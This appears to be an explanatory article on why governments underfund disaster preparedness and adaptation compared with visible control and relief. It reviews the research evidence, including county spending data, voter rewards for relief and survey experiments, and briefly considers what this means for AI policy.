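# Why governments underfund adaptation compared with visible control, and what that means for AI policy

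## What do "adaptation" and "visible control" mean?

Governments can respond to a hazard with *control at the source*, which reduces the hazard itself, or with *adaptation*, which reduces the harm done by a given level of the hazard. Cutting the emissions that warm the climate is control at the source, and building flood defences is adaptation. Economists and political scientists have long argued that governments spend too little on limiting harm in advance. Several of them blame elections, because voters notice a relief cheque or a new ban but seldom notice a storm drain that a city crew kept clear.

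Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now make a similar complaint about their own field. They think work on the risks of advanced AI concentrates on controlling the models and neglects preparing everyone else for what the models can do. Whether they are right depends on several separate questions, which are easy to confuse because of the vocabulary.

### Where a measure acts

The usual climate definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its *Annex I Glossary* defines adaptation in human systems as "the process of adjustment to actual or expected climate and its effects", to moderate harm or exploit opportunities. A coastal town that raises its sea wall is adapting. Mitigation is human action that reduces greenhouse gas emissions, for example by closing coal plants, or enhances the sinks that absorb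 these gases.

Disaster officials use "mitigation" to mean nearly the opposite of what it means in climate policy. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017), an entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines it as lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event, by means such as hazard-resistant construction, and notes that climate policy defines the word differently. So a disaster agency that asks for more mitigation money wants what a climate ministry would call adaptation. The phrase "control at the source" avoids this confusion.

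For pandemics, the line between control and adaptation usually falls at *spillover*, when a pathogen passes from an animal to a person. Markotter, Mettenleiter and colleagues (2023), in *Prevention of zoonotic spillover*, separate measures that make spillover less likely from measures that reduce its impact afterwards, such as early detection in humans, vaccines and better health systems. Covering date palm sap in Bangladesh is an example of control at the source. Bats drink from the pots in which people collect the sap and leave Nipah virus behind, and simple covers over the pot and the sap stream keep the bats out (Gurley and Plowright, 2025, *A Roadmap of Primary Pandemic Prevention Through Spillover Investigation*). The plan by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, to deliver vaccines within 100 days of a new threat is adaptation, because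 the vaccines would reduce the harm after spillover has happened.

Public health terms can be confusing here because specialists call both kinds of work "prevention". *Assessing Evidence to Guide Primary Prevention of Pathogen X* (Holmes, Vora and colleagues, 2026) defines primary prevention as stopping a disease from occurring at all. Secondary prevention stops a small outbreak from becoming a large one. Where to draw the line is partly a choice. A quarantine that holds an outbreak inside one town limits the harm from a spillover, but for the next town it looks like control at the source.

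In AI, control at the source means acting on the models, such as by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting which models companies may release. A firm that teaches its staff to recognise AI-written scam emails is adapting.

### Avoiding harm, defending against it and remedying it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". In the paper's five-step chain, someone develops a capability, the capability diffuses (becomes available to users), someone uses it in a way that could do damage, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to some wider impact. In its running example, spear phishing, a criminal uses an AI model to write deceptive emails tailored to particular people. The initial harm is the criminal's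 access to sensitive information. The impact might be that the criminal sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state, which copies the weapon.

Bernardi and colleagues call interventions in development or diffusion *capability-modifying*. For example, a company can decline to build a dangerous capability, offer the model only through an interface it monitors, or release it to a few users first. Adaptation covers the remaining steps, and the paper groups adaptations by the step each one acts on.

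Avoidance makes the harmful use rarer. In the phishing case, companies can make their employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can prosecute phishers. Prosecution comes after the crime, but it counts as avoidance because its main effect is to deter future crimes. Defence tries to make attacks fail when they occur. Companies can train staff, use software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a handful of people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval each time. Remedy reduces the harm after a break-in. A company might keep false documents on its servers so that the thief cannot tell which are real. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay that accompanies the paper, gives the more familiar example of insurance or compensation that repays victims of financial scams.

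Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation is needed because controlling AI models becomes less feasible over time. Training GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, there were 56 models, from 29 organisations, that had been trained with more computing power than GPT-3. Safeguards fail too, because small teams can cheaply strip them from an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, and clever prompting gets around many of the others. Restrictions also reduce the benefits of AI, since a filter on virology questions may hinder students and scientists as well as a would-be bioterrorist.

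These are reasons to do some adaptation as well, but they don't determine how much. Bernardi and colleagues' framework is a tool for thinking of options, and they make no claim about the merits of the particular measures they list.

The framework's categories also overlap, which matters to anyone who wants to count spending. One of the paper's examples concerns people gradually handing important decisions to AI systems. The defences it lists include heavy investment in making AI systems act in accordance with human wishes, and much of that is work on the models. The paper also recommends staged release as a way to build up adaptation, though elsewhere it treats staged release as a way of controlling diffusion. Including it under adaptation is reasonable, because a slower release gives society time to adapt. But two people who applied the framework to the same budget could reach different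 totals.

Other AI documents use the same words differently. Bernardi and colleagues (2024) define *resilience* as a society's capacity to adapt, which means being able to repeatedly identify risks, work out responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more broadly, for measures that resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to it. "Adapt" there covers only changes that leave society less vulnerable to future shocks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses nearly the same list. Backup power for a hospital is adaptation in the 2024 paper, which treats it as a remedy, but would fall under "absorb" in the 2026 report.

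### What voters can judge

In the political argument, a measure is *visible* when voters can easily judge from it whether the government did well. Formal models express this as how much voters can learn from the outcome about a politician's competence. Visibility is separate from where a measure acts, so measures that act at the same point can be more or less visible.

| | Voters can easily judge it | Voters can hardly judge it |
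|---|---|---|
| **Acts at the source** | An emissions target; a ban | Inspection of regulated firms |
| **Acts on the harm** | A sea wall; relief cheques | Drain maintenance; disease surveillance |

"Visible control" means policies that act on the source of a harm and are easy to judge, such as a target or a ban. Loose versions of the argument compare a ban with drain maintenance and note that the ban gets the attention. But the two differ in both respects, so we can't tell which difference explains the attention. A fair test of visibility would compare relief cheques with drains, or bans with inspections. To test whether governments favour acting on the source, we would need to compare equally visible policies, such as an emissions target and a sea wall.

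Some of the placements are open to dispute. Voters can see that a government adopted an emissions target and can look up whether emissions fell, but they can't see floods that didn't happen. Cherry and a co-author, in *The Curse of Intangibility*, place climate mitigation among the policies with hard-to-see results, next to vaccination and wildfire management. They call a policy intangible to the extent that people can't observe its outcome or can't tell what caused it. A sea wall does well on the first test every day, but perhaps does well on the second only after a storm. So whether a policy counts as visible often depends on whether voters are judging the act or the result, and politicians may get credit for the act alone. *The Curse of Intangibility* is work in progress, built on examples such as the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and calls for experiments to test the idea.

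### The preparedness paradox

Successful preparation removes the evidence that it was needed. This is called the *preparedness paradox*, and a common example is Y2K, a date fault that threatened to make computers misread the year 2000. Programmers repaired systems in advance and little went wrong. Slate reported that people then concluded the problem had been a ruse, although successful repairs would have produced the same result. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok describes a critic who called the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer exaggerated, overlooking the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the chemicals responsible. That treaty controlled the problem at its source, so the paradox isn't limited to adaptation. It applies to any measure that succeeds by preventing something from happening, so on its own it gives no reason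 to expect governments to prefer emission cuts to flood defences.

### Three comparisons behind one claim

People who say that governments neglect adaptation draw on research that compares quite different things.

Research on disasters compares preparedness, meaning spending before a disaster to prevent or limit damage, with relief, meaning spending afterwards to help victims and rebuild. Tabarrok's post cites a 2009 study by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra to support the point that politicians have reason to deal with emergencies but little reason to avoid them. Relief reduces the harm from a hazard that has already struck, so it is what Bernardi and colleagues call a remedy, which is a form of adaptation. Much preparedness is adaptation too. The comparison can therefore help show whether governments favour adaptation that voters can see over adaptation that they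 can't, but it provides little evidence on whether source control crowds out adaptation.

Climate finance figures do compare spending on the source of a harm with spending on adapting to it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. That share fits the claim that adaptation comes second, but it could equally be the right share if a dollar spent on cutting emissions does more good than a dollar spent on adaptation. The figure also depends on what counts as climate finance, which the IPCC notes has no agreed definition. And the split doesn't isolate the effect of visibility, because emission cuts and flood defences differ in many other ways, including who benefits.

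*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models a government that divides its effort between observable measures against a particular tactic, such as airport checkpoints, and general measures that voters cannot observe, such as infiltrating terrorist groups. In the model, electoral pressure pushes spending on the observable measures above the level that is best for society. The problem is worse when the government cares less about counterterrorism than voters do, and when terrorists have many tactics to choose from. This is a theoretical result about what rational politicians would do under certain assumptions. It supports visibility as a possible cause of underfunding, but it implies nothing about adaptation, because infiltrating a terrorist group targets the source of the threat.

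Pandemics complicate the claim that governments underfund adaptation compared with visible control. Markotter and colleagues find that international funds and treaty talks concentrate on detecting and reacting to human illness, and that preventing spillover comes last. They advocate spillover prevention, and their view of priorities is a judgement, not a measurement, but Gurley and Plowright agree that it is neglected. In Britain, according to Marginal Revolution, the official COVID-19 inquiry found that planners had focused on dealing with the impact of a disease rather than preventing its spread. In these cases the neglected side is control at the source, whereas in climate policy it is adaptation. Markotter and colleagues report a common explanation, that the value of prevention is largely invisible, and others explain the neglect of adaptation the same way. If invisibility can lead governments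 to neglect source control in one field and adaptation in another, the bias would be against whatever voters can't judge rather than against adaptation as such, and the neglected side would vary by hazard.

Governments do not always underfund invisible prevention, either. Markotter and colleagues themselves point out that governments spend vast sums on counterterrorism and the nuclear deterrent to pre-empt harm.

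### The claim as three testable parts

Put in a form that evidence could contradict, the claim comes to this:

1. *Governments underfund adaptation.* This holds if the next dollar spent on adaptation would do more good than the same dollar spent elsewhere, for instance on control at the source. What matters is the marginal return, the benefit of that next dollar, and neither a low share of the budget nor a high average return proves it. The IPCC's "adaptation gap" doesn't prove it either, because the IPCC measures the gap against a goal that society has set, and the goal could be too high or too low.
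2. *Low visibility is a cause.* This holds if, among measures with similar returns, the ones that voters can't judge get less money, and if funding rises when a measure becomes easier to judge. Governments could underfund adaptation for other reasons entirely, such as who pays and who benefits, in which case making it more visible would not help much.
3. *AI policy shares the pattern.* This needs a count of where the effort goes and some estimate of what each kind of effort achieves. Even a proven tilt towards models would not be a mistake if work on models does more good at the margin.

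Any one of these can be true without the others. Bernardi and colleagues make a narrower claim about AI. They say that work on the risks from more advanced systems focuses mostly on the models, while much of the work on less advanced systems is already adaptation. They give no figures for either point.

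## How can anyone tell that preparedness is underfunded?

Disaster spending is a good way to test the claim that governments underfund adaptation, because the United States records what it spends before and after disasters and how much damage they do. A budget is skewed under the marginal-return test if moving a dollar from one use to another would prevent more loss.

Average returns can mislead because the next project may return much more or much less than past spending did. Suppose a town spends $1 million on clearing its storm drains and avoids $20 million of flood damage. If its next-best project would also cost $1 million but would avoid only $500,000 of damage, the town should not fund it. A half-built levee has prevented no damage yet, but spending the money to finish it might prevent a great deal.

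Relief makes the test harder to apply because most of it helps people bear a loss that has already happened. A dollar probably means more to a family whose house has just flooded than to the average taxpayer, so if we count only prevented damage, relief will look close to worthless. An easier version of the test avoids this problem by leaving relief spending unchanged. If the next dollar of preparedness saves clearly more than a dollar, the government could raise that dollar through taxes or borrowing and the country would still be better off.

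### Healy and Malhotra's estimate

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated this return for the United States. They sorted federal spending in 3,141 counties into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control works and earthquake planning, then matched it to a database of damage to property and crops. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 dollars, or almost 16 to 1. Disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year in that period.

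The gap grew over those years. Each column covers the three years before a presidential election:

| | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief per person | $5.00 | $7.20 | $37.42 | $34.50 | $68.18 |
| Preparedness per person | $1.41 | $1.00 | $1.11 | $1.59 | $0.53 |
| Preparedness per dollar of relief | $0.28 | $0.14 | $0.03 | $0.05 | $0.01 |

The preparedness rows leave out grants to fire departments, which grew quickly after the September 11 attacks and mostly concerned terrorism. Including them raises the 2004 preparedness figure to $3.55 a person, or five cents per dollar of relief. The relief row leaves out about $1.8 billion a year in disaster loans.

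Healy and Malhotra tested whether a county suffered less disaster damage after it had received more preparedness money in the previous two election cycles. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for nationwide changes from one cycle to the next. Preparedness money tends to go to places that disasters have recently hit, and damage in those places usually falls afterwards anyway. Before they corrected for this, 1% more preparedness spending was associated with 0.134% less damage. The estimate fell to 0.105% after they controlled for earlier damage and relief, and separated out spending on things like training for emergency crews. Relief had no detectable effect on later damage.

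Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle over the last three cycles, so avoiding 0.105% of it would be worth $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over the previous two cycles, so 1% of it is $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in a single cycle.

A flood wall keeps working after that, but later savings are worth less today and the wall wears out. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% annual interest, or 17% over a four-year cycle, and 6% annual depreciation, or 26% over the cycle. They took the depreciation rate from a study of manufacturing equipment and buildings. Each cycle's saving is then worth the previous one divided by 1.17 × 1.26, or about 1.47. Adding up all future savings, starting one cycle ahead, means dividing $7.37 by roughly 0.48, which gives about $15.

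### How far to trust the $15

Healy and Malhotra note that the $15 return is an average. A sensible government does the most urgent projects first, so the best project it currently ignores would probably save less than the ones it has already done. In their example, Washington spends an extra $1 per person, or $291 million, and the country gains $4.07 billion. This assumes that the new money works as well as the old, and they warn that it probably wouldn't. But even if the return fell by nine-tenths, to $1.50, the spending would still pay for itself.

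The figure is also imprecise. The margin of error on the 0.105% puts the one-cycle return anywhere from about $1.60 to about $13. Only 35% of the county observations had any preparedness spending, so the estimate applies results from a minority of cases to damage across the whole country.

The zeros also cause a technical problem. Zero has no logarithm, so Healy and Malhotra added one dollar to each county's spending per person before taking logs. This hardly matters for large sums, but preparedness spending over two cycles averaged about $2.30 a person. At that level, a 1% rise in spending raises the adjusted figure by only about 0.7%, and correcting for this lowers the $7.37 to about $5.

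The estimate's omissions bias it in both directions. The damage data cover property and crops, so the return excludes the value of lives saved. But the estimate also counts only federal spending. According to *Ancestry Diversity and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021), counties fund about half of the public adaptation spending in the United States, which comes to about 0.05% of GDP. If local spending produced some of the benefit, dividing the benefit by federal dollars alone overstates the return on each federal dollar.

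### Forecast benefits

Many official figures are engineers' forecasts of what a project will save over its lifetime. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, still cites an estimate that each dollar of federal mitigation grants saves society $6. "Mitigation" here means reducing damage from disasters, so it is a form of preparedness. The estimate comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019), which covers 23 years of grants for work such as buying out flood-prone houses and adding storm shutters. It puts the cost at $27.4 billion and the eventual benefit at $157.9 billion.

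According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Data Highlight State-by-State Benefits of Federal Natural Disaster Mitigation Grants* (2019), the researchers used a representative sample of projects and left out work that federal agencies do directly, such as the Army Corps of Engineers' flood-control systems.

The largest part of the benefit, $68 billion or 43%, is avoided deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. The researchers forecast that the grants would prevent about 600 deaths and a million non-fatal injuries. Avoided property damage comes to $58.1 billion, or about $2 per dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra counted only property and crops, so their $15 is better compared with this $2, which is about a seventh as large. For wind projects, avoided property damage is only about 26 cents per dollar, and nearly all the rest of the forecast benefit is avoided casualties. Those projects may well be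 worth doing, but the case for them depends on how many injuries they prevent, which is hard to check.

Parts of *Mitigation Saves* (2020), a set of fact sheets from the National Institute of Building Sciences, come close to a marginal test. The fact sheets estimate that raising new buildings one foot above the expected height of a 100-year flood saves $550 million at a construction cost of $90 million, or 6 to 1. Raising them from one foot to five feet saves a further $4.2 billion for $900 million, or nearly 5 to 1. For hurricane-resistant houses, they use the highest standard in each state at which the extra benefit still covers the extra cost. These results suggest that returns fall slowly as buildings get safer. But builders and buyers bear most of the cost, so the results support stricter building codes more directly than larger government budgets.

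### Measured losses

Forecasts of what preparedness will save are seldom checked against real disasters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, distinguishes benefit-cost analysis, which estimates a project's lifetime benefits, from loss avoidance studies, which estimate what a project saved in a real disaster. GAO's *Disaster Resilience* (2021) counted 22 loss avoidance studies by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 20 years. Fifteen concerned floods, six hurricanes and one a tornado, and none covered wildfires or earthquakes.

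Economists have filled part of the gap by comparing counties' actual losses, as Healy and Malhotra did. Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber (2017), in *The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses*, come closest to the test set out above because they estimate returns on both preparedness and recovery spending. They found that a 1% increase in FEMA's spending on risk reduction and warnings before hurricanes cut property damage by 0.21%, while a 1% increase in spending on recovery and clean-up cut it by 0.12%. They estimated that the marginal return on long-term mitigation was almost twice the return on recovery. Moving some money towards preparedness would therefore have reduced property losses, though by far less than a ratio of 15 to 1 would imply.

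Losses depend heavily on the kind of preparedness the government buys. An earlier draft, Davlasheridze's *The Effects of Adaptation Measures on Hurricane Induced Property Losses* (2013), covers 864 Atlantic counties between 1989 and 2009. Spending on planning, public awareness and warning systems reduced losses most. Counties that effectively enforced building codes lost about $2 million less on average. Large structural projects such as dams and levees were associated with *higher* losses. People may build more behind a levee, or a storm may be too strong for it. Governments may also build levees where the amount of property at risk is growing, in which case the levees didn't cause the higher losses.

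Miao and Davlasheridze (2024) extended this work to floods and storms in more than 1,800 counties between 2000 and 2019. The Emergency Management Performance Grant, which pays for state and local emergency planning and capacity, reduced later flood damage more than any other federal programme they studied. Healy and Malhotra had classed the same programme as response-related preparedness, a category for which they found no detectable effect overall. The two studies cover different years and hazards, but their disagreement is a reason not to treat any single programme's return as settled. Miao and Davlasheridze also found that federal aid for emergency work during disasters strongly reduced later damage, so some spending recorded as relief also works as preparedness.

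The best recent evidence on a marginal benefit comes from a study of hurricane forecasts. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) examined the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. People protect themselves too little when a forecast is too low and waste money on precautions when it is too high, so Molina and Rudik measured how each county's damage and recovery costs rose with the size of the forecast error. Underestimating the wind by 10 metres per second added about $220 million to a county's damage. Their method let them value a small gain in accuracy without observing every precaution people took.

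Molina and Rudik estimate that improvements in hurricane forecasts since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The saving from one average hurricane exceeds what the federal government spent on all weather forecasting in 2015. Households seem to value the improvements at far less, about $300 million a year in earlier surveys. Molina and Rudik also estimate what a further gain in accuracy would be worth, but not what it would cost, which the government would need to know to decide whether to buy it.

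Not every measured return is high. *Ancestry Diversity and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* cites a study that valued a protective dune by the extra price buyers paid for the buildings behind it. The result implies a return of 65 cents per dollar spent, though that estimate would be too low if buyers underestimated the risk.

Relief also has measurable returns. Arora, Khaitan and Tran (2026), in *Do Politics Shape Economic Recovery through Federal Disaster Assistance?*, estimate that each extra dollar of federal disaster aid adds $1.79 to $1.98 to a county's economic growth in the following year. This growth isn't comparable with avoided damage, and some of it may come at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere. But moving a dollar out of relief gives up some benefit, so preparedness has to return well over $1 to justify the switch.

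There is fairly strong evidence that American preparedness spending has, on average, more than paid for itself. There is moderate evidence, mostly about hurricanes, that the next dollar would too. Evidence on the size of the shortfall is weak, and Healy and Malhotra say they don't know the best mix of relief and preparedness.

### Where the money goes now

Their spending data end in 2004, and preparedness budgets have grown since. GAO found that FEMA committed over $11 billion to mitigation grants in fiscal years 2010 to 2018, or about $1.2 billion a year. A former FEMA grant reviewer estimates roughly $17 billion for 2022 to 2025, or just over $4 billion a year (*Is FEMA’s Mitigation funding an Unrestricted ATM for States?*, 2026).

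The nearest figure for relief is a 2019 Congressional Budget Office estimate, reported in the R Street Institute's *What are we getting right (and wrong) on federal hurricane relief?*, of about $17 billion a year in federal hurricane relief, in 2017 dollars. On that estimate, hurricane relief alone costs about four times as much as FEMA's recent mitigation grants for all hazards. But the two figures cover different years, hazards and programmes, so they don't give a current ratio to compare with the 16 to 1 of 1985 to 2004. Both are also American figures, so they don't show how other governments divide their money.

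Although mitigation grants have grown, much of the federal preparedness budget still becomes available only after a disaster. FEMA awarded about 88% of the mitigation grant money from 2010 to 2018 through two post-disaster programmes, and the former reviewer notes that the yearly total depends largely on how many disasters the president has declared in the preceding years.

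## Do voters reward relief and ignore preparedness?

Politicians who want to be re-elected have little reason to fund preparedness if voters give them no credit for it. Healy and Malhotra tested this with the county data they also used to estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15. They found that the president's party gained votes in counties that received more relief spending, but not in counties that received more preparedness spending. In more recent surveys, most Americans say they would put preparedness first, which seems to contradict this result. Both findings may be right, and how they fit together affects whether visibility is the problem.

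### Relief and votes, 1988 to 2004

Healy and Malhotra covered five presidential elections. For each county, they tried to explain the incumbent party's share of the vote, meaning the share won by the party that held the White House:

vote share = county effect + year effect + *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share

As in the damage estimate, the county and year effects remove lasting local differences and nationwide changes, so the results depend on whether the president's party did unusually well in a county after unusually high spending there. Damage and spending cover the three years before the election and are again measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person.

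The estimate for *b* is 0.454. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person, which moves a county from about the 66th percentile to the 93rd, increases the logged figure by ln 11 − ln 2, or about 1.70. The incumbent party therefore gains 0.454 × 1.70, or about 0.77 percentage points. The estimate for *c* is −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, the same increase in preparedness spending would gain the party only about 0.1 points.

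Healy and Malhotra also estimated that 1% more relief over a four-year term costs about $122 million and gains about 4,500 votes out of 100 million, or roughly $27,000 per vote. They note that the political scientist Jowei Chen had found a price of $21,000 in politically moderate Florida precincts after the 2004 hurricanes. The cost varies widely around these averages, because in a logarithmic model the first dollars of relief gain the most votes. If a third of residents vote, raising relief from $1 to $10 a person costs only about $3,500 per vote gained.

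The main weakness is that presidents don't hand out relief at random. Healy and Malhotra found that a county received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point it had given the incumbent party at the previous election. They control for that earlier vote, but if an administration also sends relief to places where it expects to gain votes, the estimated effect of relief will include votes that the party would have won anyway. Preparedness money did not favor counties that had supported the incumbent party. This is what we would expect if politicians think that relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't.

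Relief spending doesn't always win votes, either. The federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the Republicans, who held the presidency, lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters had already judged the administration by the botched rescue effort, which the news covered far more than the spending that followed.

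### Testing the reasons

Healy and Malhotra found little support for three possible explanations of why preparedness earns no votes. The first is that a flood wall may take ten years to build, so voters may not know which president to credit. But voters also didn't reward projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, which made up about 45% of preparedness spending. The second is that voters remember only the last few months, but spending in the year before the election had about the same effect as spending over three years. The third is that voters overlook small projects, but they didn't start to respond once projects passed a certain size.

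The test that did find a difference separated payments to individuals from spending on things a whole community shares. The Crop Disaster Program, which compensates farmers for lost crops, counts as direct payment, while grants that help local governments clear debris count as collective spending. Where a programme did both, Healy and Malhotra used federal records of who received the money to divide it.

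The table uses their estimates to show how many points the incumbent party would gain in a county by raising each kind of spending from $1 to $10 a person.

| | Estimated gain, in points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.89 | +0.46 to +1.32 |
| Collective relief | −0.09 | −0.62 to +0.45 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.22 | −1.94 to +1.50 |
| Collective preparedness | −0.17 | −0.46 to +0.12 |

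Voters rewarded the government for cheques but did not detectably reward it for clearing their streets after a storm, even though street clearing is among the most visible kinds of public spending. This counts against the simplest version of the visibility argument, in which voters reward whatever they notice.

This is less of a problem for the stricter version, in which voters reward what lets them judge the government. Someone who receives a cheque knows what it is worth and who sent it, while someone who watches a crew haul away a fallen tree may not know that Washington paid and may thank the mayor. (Healy and Malhotra also checked governors, and voters don't seem to reward them for federal relief.) But voters may instead reward cheques simply because they like receiving money. A cheque is both easy to judge and privately valuable, so we can't tell from its success which quality wins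 votes.

Preparedness money paid to individuals, such as a grant for storm shutters, would help to separate the two. If voters reward private benefits, a shutter grant should win votes even if its recipient never learns whether the shutters were needed. But only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the margin of error in the table's third row is wide, and Healy and Malhotra warn against concluding much from that result.

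They also had no data on news coverage and used only project size to test whether people notice preparedness. Size is a poor measure of public attention, because a town could spend millions on drains that residents never hear about, while a modest scheme promoted by an active mayor could make the local news every week.

Voters may reward preparedness spending more when it is well publicised. In the late 1990s, FEMA chose 57 communities for Project Impact, which gave each of them $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, while the Democrat Bill Clinton was president, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable in Project Impact counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this evidence only suggestive, since they couldn't control for other differences between the counties.

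Attention can also fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller, but the wording is unlikely to explain most of it.

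### What people tell survey researchers

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters value from their votes. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, which the *Journal of Politics* published in April 2026. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using online samples weighted to resemble the population rather than random draws from it.

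In 2021, 69% of respondents wanted the government to put preparedness before relief, 20% wanted the reverse, and the rest chose "other". Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in the government also put preparedness first. Before anyone had mentioned the distinction, 30% of respondents brought up some form of preparedness in their own words, and 33% brought up relief.

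Respondents also still favored preparedness after reading counterarguments. Half of them rated nine reasons for putting preparedness first, then said how much they agreed with doing so. The other half also read ten reasons for putting relief first before answering the same question. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting preparedness first was 0.80 in the first group and 0.72 in the second. Support for putting relief first was 0.61 when people had read only the case for relief and 0.55 when they had read both cases.

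The survey's wording probably increased support for preparedness. Gilens and colleagues called it "prevention" and told respondents that this means the government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster". Hardly anyone would choose a flood followed by a relief cheque over no flood at all. But most of what governments buy under this heading only reduces the damage from a flood, by an amount nobody can be sure of beforehand. The pandemic may also have increased support. In 2023, among people asked only about natural disasters, about 59% put prevention first. That is still a clear majority, and it is the figure most comparable with Healy and Malhotra's data.

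#### The candidate experiment

Politicians care more about votes than opinions, so Gilens and colleagues also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election. Each respondent considered four versions of the governor, one for each combination of increasing or not increasing spending on preparedness and on relief. Governors who increased spending had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for each version, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

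Spending more on preparedness raised the governor's score by 0.129, which was 3.3 times the 0.039 increase from spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more preparedness spending and 1.5 points with more relief spending.

There are two reasons to think a real governor would gain much less. First, the published questionnaire presents the governor after the arguments, so respondents had just read claims such as that each dollar of prevention may save $15. Second, the experiment left out nearly everything else that decides elections. As a substitute for party loyalty and other such influences, Gilens and colleagues told a random half of respondents to imagine that they had voted for this governor last time. This raised the governor's score by only 0.041, about a third of the effect of preparedness spending,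 although in real elections a voter's past choice is usually one of the best predictors of the next one.

#### Real ballots

Some Americans vote on preparedness directly, because states put certain spending plans to a referendum. Gilens and colleagues searched a national database for ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 that dealt specifically with natural disasters, and found 12. Legislatures had referred 11 of these to voters at general elections, and nine of the 11 (82%) passed. Between 1990 and 2016, 75% of all measures referred this way passed.

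Eleven measures is a small sample, and some count as preparedness only loosely. One that passed in Louisiana in 2020 let the state use its budget reserve for costs from federally declared disasters, which sounds more like relief. Another, in Missouri, created a reserve for emergencies and revenue shortfalls. But without these two, seven of nine (78%) passed, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Voters approve preparedness measures about as often as they approve other measures that legislatures put to them.

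Gilens and colleagues also tried to check whether polls on preparedness predict votes, but they could find a pre-election poll for only one of the 12 measures, California's Proposition 1E of 2006, which borrowed about $4 billion for levees and other flood defences. In the poll, 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion supported the measure, and it won 64.3% of the vote. According to Healy and Malhotra, it also won 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly protect. But the vote came the year after Hurricane Katrina, which supporters cited in the official argument for the measure.

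These referendums are good evidence that people will pay for preparedness when asked. They don't show that people choose politicians on that basis, though Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* describes them as if they do.

#### Dividing $100 million

People show less enthusiasm for preparedness when asked to divide a budget. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans how they would split $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness.

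Bechtel and Mannino read this figure as weak support for preparedness, since the public wants to spend significantly less than half on the option with the better return. Gilens and colleagues read it as strong support, because 48% is far more than the government spends. By Bechtel and Mannino's own count, federal relief spending was about thirty times preparedness spending between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received about 3% of the total. Gilens and colleagues have the better reading on whether voters cause the shortfall, because a budget that matched the median answer would give preparedness roughly fifteen times that share.

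However, people often split money near the middle when they have no firm view, and Bechtel and Mannino found signs that many of their respondents had none. They told a random third of the sample that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, this group gave preparedness $5.25 million more than the control group's $44.4 million. The effect is real and was similar among Republicans and Democrats, but it is small for such a dramatic claim, and it left the average split almost exactly even.

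In a second experiment, Bechtel and Mannino asked people about a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million, and varied its price at random. Support was about 63 on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $14 million and about 68 when it cost $2 million. Cutting the price to a seventh raised support only slightly, which suggests that people were reacting mostly to the general idea of a dam.

Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference to how people would spend the money, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured it by asking them or by checking the damage and injuries recorded in their counties. More patient people, however, gave preparedness about two percentage points more of the budget and were clearly more supportive of the dam.

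### What legislators believe

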